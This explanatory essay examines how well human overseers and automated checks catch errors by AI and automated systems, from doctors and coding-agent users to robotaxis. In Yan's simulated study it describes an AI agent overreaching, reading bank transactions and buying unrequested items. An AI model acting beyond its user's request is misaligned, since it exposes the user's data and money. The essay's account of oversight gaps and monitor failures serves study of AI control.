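Users of chatbots and AI agents make a similar choice when they decide whether to check an answer. The most direct test would be to tell some users that an AI has safeguards, tell others nothing, and count how often each group checks. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) tabulate 18 studies of how people handle AI errors, none of which ran this test. They conclude that researchers have yet to establish whether people check an AI's answers less when an organisation backs it.

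Some indirect evidence comes from *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), which asked eight people what they would think of a chatbot that labelled its own confidence. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already verified the answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that". In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that labels and sources had small effects on how people initially judged an answer, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. The experiment measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone checked less.

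*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI system for reviewing scientific literature that makes users stop at checkpoints. After a short session, 22 of 63 users still reported high trust in summaries that nobody had checked. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the checkpoints raised or lowered that trust.

Warning people that an AI makes mistakes has weak and mixed effects in the studies Blanchard and colleagues review. Telling people where a system tends to fail looks more promising, perhaps because they then know which answers to check.

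### Carelessness or a sensible use of attention

Checking an AI's answers less can be reasonable when the AI becomes more reliable. Suppose an AI gets 1% of its answers wrong, a check catches 80% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. A check then saves an average of 0.01 × 0.8 × $1,000 = $8, so it is worth doing if it takes $5 worth of the user's time. If a better model halves the error rate, a check saves only $4 on average and is no longer worth the time.

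Now suppose the error rate stays at 1% but half of each loss falls on someone else. A check is still worth $8 overall but only $4 to her, so she stops checking. An observer would see the same behaviour as in the first case, where stopping was a sensible response to a better machine. Here, though, her decision is moral hazard, and each check she skips costs people $3 more than it saves.

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know when people relax as well as how much. Someone who has sensibly reallocated her attention checks less where the machine is reliable and keeps checking where it isn't. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports such data from an experiment in which people made decisions with a language model. When the display showed how uncertain the model was about its whole answer, participants reported searching the internet in 40% of responses when the model was right and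 51% when it was wrong. Without any uncertainty display, the difference was not significant. The display helped people direct their checks, although they still reported no search in about half of the cases where the model was wrong.

An equivalent study of partial automation would record where drivers look on an empty, straight motorway and as they approach roadworks that the system handles badly. Much of the distraction in the Volvo study may be fairly harmless if drivers look up in time for the roadworks, but it is dangerous if they look down just as often there. Researchers would also need the crash rate with the system on and off for the same drivers on the same roads.

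People may not learn from experience alone how much to rely on a system. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "calibration debt" for what builds up when a system works well so often that people come to rely on it more than its performance justifies. Severe failures may be too rare to correct them. If a system fails badly once in 10,000 uses, someone who uses it ten times a week will wait an average of 19 years to see it happen. She could pay close attention to her own experience throughout that time and still misjudge the risk.

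### When somebody else pays

The break-even point can differ between groups exposed to the risk. A seat belt might halve a driver's chance of dying in a crash, so she would have to get into twice as many dangerous situations to lose the benefit. The belt doesn't protect a pedestrian she hits, so for him *d* is zero, the break-even multiplier is 1, and any extra carelessness on her part leaves him worse off. Peltzman's figures suggested this pattern, which a fall in total deaths could hide.

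Automatic braking that detects pedestrians protects people outside the car as well as those inside it. Lane-keeping protects people outside the car only in some situations. It may stop a distracted driver from drifting into a motorcyclist, but it won't help a child who runs into the road if the car fails to detect her and the driver isn't paying attention.

Other people's carelessness can also hurt the machine's user. A driver who cuts in front of a robotaxi may make it brake so hard that its passenger is hurt. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that easy automatic recovery from errors could also lead the developers of AI agents to weaken their initial checks.

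Morris and colleagues suggest that designers could make a driverless car less cautious, or have it occasionally do something safe but unexpected, so that other drivers stop taking advantage of it. Both measures would also make the car less predictable for cyclists and pedestrians who had done nothing careless.

Tesla's lockout put more of the burden on the driver. If a driver ignored every warning, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and stayed off for the rest of the trip. In the month-long study this happened 16 times, 12 of them to one driver. Losing the system didn't deter that driver for long, and the lockout didn't affect the many others who looked away from the road but nudged the wheel in time to avoid it.

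## Whether a human overseer catches the machine's errors

The safety a human overseer adds depends on how many of the machine's errors she catches. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong, an error rate of 1%. An overseer who catches 90% of the errors leaves 10, which lowers the rate to 0.1%. One who catches 30% leaves 70, or 0.7%. A machine that made a tenth as many errors would also leave 10, without any overseer.

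If the machine's error rate is *e* and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, the remaining error rate is *e*(1 − *c*). This formula leaves out the correct decisions a reviewer overturns, which in the hypothetical hospital outnumbered the errors the doctor fixed.

We can use the same numbers to estimate when a check is worth the time. At five minutes each, 10,000 reviews take about 833 hours. That is about nine hours per error caught for the reviewer who catches 90, and about 28 for the reviewer who catches 30. With the better machine, the weaker reviewer would catch only three errors, at about 278 hours each. That much time might still be worthwhile for a hospital trying to avoid sending home a patient with a brain bleed, but not for an office looking for a misfiled email.

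An organisation can also check fewer cases. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors fall among 1,000 cases that staff can recognise in advance as risky. A reviewer who checks only those cases and catches half of the 60 errors finds 30. The weaker reviewer also found 30, but had to check all 10,000 cases, which took ten times as long.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* describes a 2016 experiment with a simulated fire. Every participant followed a guide robot, including those who had already seen it malfunction. In 2019, Green and Chen asked people to predict defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. They did worse than the score alone, and seeing the score led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and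 lower risk for white ones. Gaube and colleagues cite that experiment as evidence that oversight can introduce errors and biases of its own.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish catching errors from a more ambitious goal, "synergy", in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Wilson and colleagues, found that such pairs on average did not achieve this. A 2026 meta-analysis of people working with language models, cited in *From model failure to system harm*, found possible but highly uncertain benefits that depended on the task.

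Medicine has the most detailed experiments on what happens when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

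The suggestions in that experiment were simulated, and few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong three times in ten, so the figures don't apply to ordinary practice. But an error rate that high should have made the readers suspicious, and it usually didn't.

A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore the recommendations. One group got unaltered recommendations, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The group given errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group,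 a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

That average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half the cases contained no error. If the entire loss came from the three cases with errors, accuracy on those cases fell by about 28 points. About 70% of doctors in both groups consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals that does allow this comparison. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them less accurate than they were unaided.

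People may defer to any confident adviser, human or machine. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment in which wrong advice lowered doctors' accuracy whether the researchers said it came from an AI or from a radiologist.

Evidence from working clinics is rarer. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had a panel of doctors review 1,469 consultations from 16 Kenyan primary care clinics where staff could ask a language model for advice. The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 of them. Clinicians fully adopted this advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48 (42%).

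In some of the 48, clinicians probably ignored the harmful advice without recognizing it as harmful, since they changed nothing in response to the AI in 62% of consultations across the whole sample. The clinics may still have been safer with the system. The AI's advice reduced a risk in the clinicians' own first notes in 118 consultations, while harmful advice reached the final notes in 67, and follow-up found no patients hurt by the harmful advice.

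Researchers can measure detection more directly by planting errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI's assessments of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

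### Programmers who approve an agent's actions

Programmers who use AI agents regularly make this kind of check. The agent asks permission to run a command or change a file, and the programmer approves or refuses. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because an attentive programmer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all were safe.

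Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers to see how people respond to an unsafe command. During each tester's coding session, the software displayed one clearly dangerous command in place of the real request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured, and none of their own files were at risk, so programmers at work might check commands more carefully. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was replacing manual approval with an automated check.

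Programmers' own reports support this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who said they closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61%. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command that deletes a database or reads a password file may leave no trace in the finished code.

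Knowing about the risks of agents wasn't associated with more careful review. Among programmers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more incidents and approve more requests without close review. Programmers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. The sample wasn't representative, so the percentages are rough, but there is no sign in the survey that people review actions more closely when more is at stake.

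In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who approved or refused every action blocked 59.6% of these seven. Allowing some of the others may not have been a mistake, since a traveller might welcome a lounge pass she hadn't asked for.

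| Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists (*Augmentation or erosion?*) | Wrong suggestions about mammograms | 20% to 46%, rising with experience |
| Kenyan clinicians (Agweyu and colleagues) | Harmful advice in real consultations | At most 42% |
| Doctors (*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*) | Errors in AI-drafted messages | About 25% to 33% |
| Education experts (*EduPanel*) | Wrong assessments of teaching videos | 44% |
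| Professional testers (Anthropic) | One dangerous command | 13.6% |
| Members of the public (Yan) | Actions beyond the task | 59.6% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the groups, but none comes near 90%, and several are close to the weaker reviewer in the arithmetic. An organisation that relies on a reviewer to remove nine errors in ten needs its own evidence that she does.

### Why people miss errors

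A good machine's errors are hard to catch partly because they are rare. A reviewer who handles 30 cases a day from a machine that errs 1% of the time meets an error about every three days. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, she meets one about every 33 working days, and she has less reason to expect an error and less practice in recognising one. An improvement in *e* may therefore also lower *c*. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the radiologists received wrong suggestions on almost a third of scans and still followed most of them.

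When a machine produces more work at greater speed, its overseer has less time for each decision. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% of programmers agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code their agents produced. Half of all respondents said that agents had reduced their workload but also rated at least five of ten supervision tasks as very or extremely demanding. An employer who measured only the time saved would miss these demands.

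Fluent output may hide mistakes, and 51% of the programmers found it hard to spot problems in code that looked plausible. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it a plausible concern that fluency itself makes people more gullible, but says the studies it reviewed did not test this directly. The Pakistani trial inserted errors into the AI's recommendations but did not compare smooth wording with clumsy wording.

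Someone who sees the machine's answer first tends to start from it and adjust too little, an effect known as anchoring. Checking then becomes a search for reasons to disagree. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output takes more work to verify.

Repeated requests also bring on the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through quickly from the start. Even if fatigue explains the whole drop, testers early in a session still missed about 83% of the dangerous commands.

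People may not notice that they have stopped checking. In a small study of everyday AI use reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe paying less attention to an AI's work but often didn't recognise the lapse as it happened. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, AI advice made 65 students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. The students could tell that the AI had changed their minds but apparently not whether the change was an improvement. An overseer's confidence in her own oversight is therefore poor evidence that it works.

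### What the remedies have gained

Training and explanations are usually the first proposals for helping overseers catch errors. The Pakistani doctors had 20 hours of training and still lost 14 points, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much worse they would have done without it. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations of the AI's output did not significantly reduce that loss.

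A later trial had more success by telling doctors when to be suspicious. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations. Three of the recommendations contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of scores from three other language models.

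Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true gain could be small. Qazi and colleagues tested both parts of the remedy together, so their effects can't be separated. The ratings are the more likely cause, since a general accuracy figure doesn't show which three cases are wrong. If so, human oversight improved because the doctors were given another machine check.

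Having people judge before they see the AI's answer should reduce anchoring, but the evidence is thin. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* recommends recording the doctor's and the model's judgments independently, but describes the idea as hypothesis-generating. In *EduPanel*, experts who had their own ratings could revise them after seeing the AI's. They revised only 21% of their ratings when the AI was wrong and only 17% when it was right. Committing to a judgment first may therefore make people less likely to adopt the AI's errors, but also less likely to benefit from its correct answers. Reviewing everything twice, once without the AI, also uses up much of the time the AI saved.

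Some researchers would withhold the AI's advice in selected cases. *From model failure to system harm* cites one such strategy that reduced automation bias. However, the doctor also loses the advice in cases where it was right.

Planted errors have proved useful for measuring detection, but the experiments above used them only for that and did not show that they make reviewers better. They might improve detection by making errors less rare. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases and the employer plants ten more errors, the reviewer meets 11 instead of one. The employer must then make sure that no planted error causes harm. Measuring a reviewer's catch rate also requires a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 6 of 20, the measured rate is 30%, but that result is compatible with a true rate from about 12% to 54%.

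Breaks and rotation are sensible proposals, but no trial has tested them in this setting, and Anthropic's figures suggest their benefit would be limited. If a break restored a tired tester completely, her chance of refusing a dangerous command would rise from 5% to 17%. She would catch more than three times as many of these commands but still miss most of them.

Fewer but weightier approvals would suit many programmers. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents, and 11 preferred to check in at key milestones. The most common worry, shared by 13 of the 21, was subtle bugs that pass review. Claude Code's users reject more when the decision is bigger, turning down 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of its requests for individual permissions. They presumably reject some plans over taste or cost rather than danger, but the rejections do show that people are reading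 the plans.

Approving a plan protects the user only if the agent keeps to it. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers also set limits in advance, planned jointly with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the results. Mitchell and colleagues, citing that research, warn that developers sometimes treat a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

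Yan tried a different way of reducing requests by having 35 participants set standing rules before the simulated day began. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than those asked to approve each action. They also did not reliably save time once the minutes spent setting rules were counted.

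Most of the harm came from participants' later approvals rather than from the rules themselves. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People without rules approved 40% of the same actions. Writing a rule may have made participants feel that the risky part was already under control, but the experiment did not test this.

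For a third group in the same experiment, an AI model approved routine actions and referred doubtful ones to the participants. It referred ten actions, including all seven that went beyond the task and should have been refused. Participants still approved those seven 46% of the time. Sending people fewer and riskier requests did not by itself make them stricter.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) use 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners to warn designers about permission systems that learn from past approvals. These systems can stop asking about actions that a user has often allowed, but the user may have approved them more from fatigue than preference. In that case, the system would turn a tired user's habit into a permanent rule. Salerno and colleagues suggest making consequential actions easier to review and showing clearly whether the user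 can undo them.

### Letting AI check AI

An automated check can review every action in a moment. In Anthropic's experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), and its performance didn't change with session length. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users had chosen their own settings and a model graded the harm.

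Adding human review to the automated check would have helped less than their separate catch rates suggest. The automated check missed 11% of dangerous commands, or 116. People caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw, so they should have caught about 16 of those 116. They caught six, so the two checks together would have missed 110. Multiplying two checks' miss rates gives the combined miss rate only if the second check catches the same share of what the first missed as of everything else. People did worse on the commands the software missed, perhaps because a command that looks harmless to software often looks harmless to a person too.

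Two AI checkers can have the same problem, especially if they were trained on similar data. Suppose each catches 90 of 100 errors. If they fail independently, one error gets past both on average. If eight of the errors are of a kind that neither can recognise, at least eight get past both, and a third checker with the same weakness would miss those eight too.

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all of them together found 93, so checkers with different weaknesses can catch many more errors together than any one does alone. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The experiment did not count false alarms, which also add up when several checkers are combined.

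*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that AI systems that check clinical notes have the same weakness in detecting omissions. The weakness persisted across model families, and five kinds of remedy, including different instructions and more votes from the checker, failed to make detection good enough to use. The doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages also missed many omissions, but no more often than they missed other errors. A person who checks poorly overall can still help catch the errors that machines are worst at, although the two results come from different tasks.

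An automated check also changes what reaches the overseer. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the check stops nine of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones for her to review. She now has about 109 actions to review instead of 10,000, so she can give each one proper attention, and one in twelve is dangerous instead of one in a thousand. But 100 of the 109 are false alarms, which may teach her to approve flagged actions out of habit, and the tenth dangerous action never reaches her.

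People still have to decide what the check should forbid and how many false alarms to accept in order to stop one more dangerous action. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers rely on. Outsiders also have reason to ask how much protection a developer's safeguards provide. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, the evaluation group METR tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

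Someone also has to test the checker, and reading a sample of the actions it let through is a slow way to do it. In the example, one dangerous action is among about 9,900 that passed, so an overseer who read 500 at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding it. She would learn much more in the same time by giving the checker 500 actions she knew to be dangerous and counting how many it let through, provided they resembled the ones the agent might really take.

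## Whether people can still manage when the machine fails

When a machine fails, or an overseer switches it off, a fallback has to take over its work. The fallback may be a person, a procedure or a second system, and three kinds of dependence undermine it. In the hypothetical hospital, doctors would have to read the head scans themselves that night. They can't do that if they have lost the skill, or if the hospital no longer employs enough of them. Sending the patients elsewhere won't help if every hospital nearby uses the same software.

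| Who depends on the machine | What is missing when it fails | How to find out beforehand | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | The skill | Test her with the machine off | Perhaps weeks for a rusty skill, but the full training period for one she never learned |
| An organisation | Staff and procedures | Switch the machine off during a busy shift | Months to hire people, years to train specialists |
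| A society | A system that is still working | Trace which services share a supplier, an update or a network | Often years, because someone has to build the alternatives |

The times are rough estimates and vary with the work.

An organisation can become dependent on AI even if its staff lose no skill. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI cut the work of reading scans by 44%. A clinic that reduced its radiologists' hours to match could read only 56% of its scans on a day when the software failed, even if its radiologists were as good as ever. Routine screening can wait a few days, but an emergency department with the same staffing would be in trouble within hours.

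### Doctors who find fewer growths without AI

The best-known evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a camera is passed through the bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to spot these growths. The centres used AI only on some days, so their doctors still did many procedures without it.

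In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience, so it would be surprising if their skills faded in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was helping. If the problem is attention, doctors might recover faster than from a loss of skill.

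The study was observational and had no comparison group of centres without AI. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. The doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking.

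The patients may also have changed. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, below the 28.4% they found before they had AI. Their own detection may have worsened so much that the AI couldn't make up the difference. But in a trial, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If unaided doctors would normally find adenomas in 21% of the second group of patients, AI would raise that to about 25%, even if the doctors had lost no skill. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and the fall remained, so any difference between the two groups that explains it would have to be in something else.

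The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good result to be followed by a more ordinary one. That would explain why the rate fell further at some centres than others, but it explains less well why it fell at all four. Advanced adenomas matter most for cancer, and the number found per colonoscopy hardly changed, but they were too rare for a study of this size to rule out a meaningful decline.

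In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The table shows the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
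|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3 | 26.7 | 27.2 |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9 | 39.5 | 36.3 |

Neither group did significantly worse after giving up the AI than before. But the trial doesn't rule out a fall of about five points for the experienced doctors, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors had also gained nothing from the AI while they had it, so they may not have relied on it, and losing it may have made little difference. The inexperienced doctors did benefit, but by the last phase they were almost a year and a half further into the study, and ordinary learning could have hidden a loss.

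Pedersen and colleagues point out that when the Polish doctors' unaided detection fell, they were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish effect, if real, may therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. A three-year study summarised in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) found no decline even while AI remained in use. Among its 53 doctors, those who already detected many adenomas kept improving in unaided procedures, and the others showed no significant change. Over three years, however, growing experience could offset some loss of skill, which is also a weakness of the Norwegian result for beginners.

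There is therefore little evidence that AI makes doctors worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of this decline among clinicians and found only the Polish study. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested them all unaided, would settle much of the question.

Losing unaided skill may also be a reasonable trade. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call it "skill reallocation". A doctor who trusts the AI to notice small growths might spend less effort scanning each image and more exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think this is unsafe only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills it needs when the AI is absent or wrong.

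### Skills people never learn

The Polish doctors had old skills to recover, but beginners who start with AI may never acquire such skills. In an experiment published in 2026, Anthropic asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two coding tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them knew. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

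Engineers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had coded by hand. They finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people most need when overseeing AI-written code. The engineers without AI had made more mistakes during the task, and Anthropic suggests that fixing them taught these engineers to debug.

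Scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four engineers who had it write everything averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the seven may have been more eager to learn. The quiz also came immediately after the task, so it can't show what anyone would know a year later.

Other experiments have found that AI helps people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who had AI during a study session scored higher on a test afterward than students who didn't. The session raised scores by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, and AI added about a quarter of a standard deviation more. A smaller advantage remained a week later. Excluding students who admitted breaking the rules during the first test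 reduced the benefit to 0.15 standard deviations.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares several such experiments and reports a pattern that could reconcile their results. Across trials with 1,222 participants in total, AI improved immediate performance but lowered later unaided performance, mainly among people who had asked for finished answers. Those who had asked for explanations or hints tended to keep what they had learned. People chose how to use the AI, so the pattern is only suggestive. An employer could test it by giving some trainees an assistant that explains and others one that only gives answers.

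An employer can't judge what trainees can do alone by how well they work with AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three phases, with AI available only in the second. In the third, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't, and their scores with AI had overstated how well they would do without it. Weaker players may have been more likely to ask for help, which could explain the slower rate, but their scores with AI would still be a poor guide to their unaided ability.

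### When there is no time to relearn

A skill that takes a few weeks of practice to recover doesn't help someone who needs it in the next minute. The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had about four minutes between the autopilot disconnecting and the crash. French investigators found that the airspeed sensors were working again within about a minute, but by then the plane was already in the climb that led to its stall.

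The investigators also found that the two junior pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. On a long flight, the autopilot normally does all the flying at that height, so thousands of hours in the cockpit had given them almost no practice at the task they suddenly faced. In their reply to van de Sande and colleagues, the Polish researchers cite research that found a similar loss of manual skill among airline pilots. We can't tell from the crash alone how much lost skill contributed to it, because the cockpit warnings were confusing and the junior pilots may never have had the skill.

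A good fallback has to work in the time available. A hospital whose scan-reading software fails can call in another doctor within an hour. A pilot whose autopilot fails has less time, and must either already know how to fly without it or have an aircraft that can keep itself stable while the crew works out what happened.

### When every copy fails together

A shared system can fail less often than the people it replaces and still cause a much larger emergency. Imagine 10,000 taxi drivers, each with an independent 1% chance of breaking down on any given day. On average, 100 break down each day. The standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so the daily number is almost always between 70 and 130.

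If 10,000 robotaxis replace them, all sharing one system with a 0.001 probability of failing everywhere on a given day, the expected number of breakdowns is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 a day, a tenth of the earlier figure. But on 999 days out of 1,000 there are none, and about once every three years all 10,000 cars stop at once, which engineers call a common-mode failure.

Which arrangement is safer depends on what happens to a stranded car. If the city can recover 150 cars a day, it can keep up with human drivers' breakdowns almost every day. When the robotaxis' shared system fails, it leaves 9,850 cars in the road, an average of nearly ten unrecovered cars a day over the long run. The robotaxis therefore leave far more cars blocking streets, even though they break down far less on average.

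Dividing the fleet among ten suppliers whose systems fail independently would limit most failures to 1,000 cars. The expected number of breakdowns would stay at ten a day, but some supplier would fail about every 100 days. With only 150 recoveries a day, the city would still have 850 cars in the road after the first day. The extra suppliers would solve the problem only if the city could recover about 1,000 cars a day. Even then, if all ten suppliers relied on the same mobile network, their systems could fail together when it went down.

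The largest recent example of a common-mode failure involved ordinary software. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers could not restart normally. Staff had to repair them one at a time, so the recovery depended on how many people could reach the machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

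### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes wait for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment, as a precaution. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a surge of confirmation requests created a backlog.

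Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55. The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to move the rest. Waymo says some of these stops had other causes, such as congestion.

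About 70 remote workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That can work well if cars get confused at different times, but in a power cut they all need help at once. Delays grow quickly once requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. If 20 workers each answer one request a minute, few cars wait long at 15 requests a minute. At 25, the queue grows by five cars a minute, and after an hour 300 cars are waiting and the next one faces a 15-minute delay.

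The power cut also overloaded the city workers who had to deal with the stalled cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that emergency dispatchers received about 40% more calls than on an average day. The dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire.

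The city admits that it can't fully separate the effects of the robotaxis from those of the power cut, and that most of the emergency calls had nothing to do with the robotaxis. But it had an earlier warning on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times without getting an effective response and the mayor had to text the company. Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calling the December stoppage an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software.

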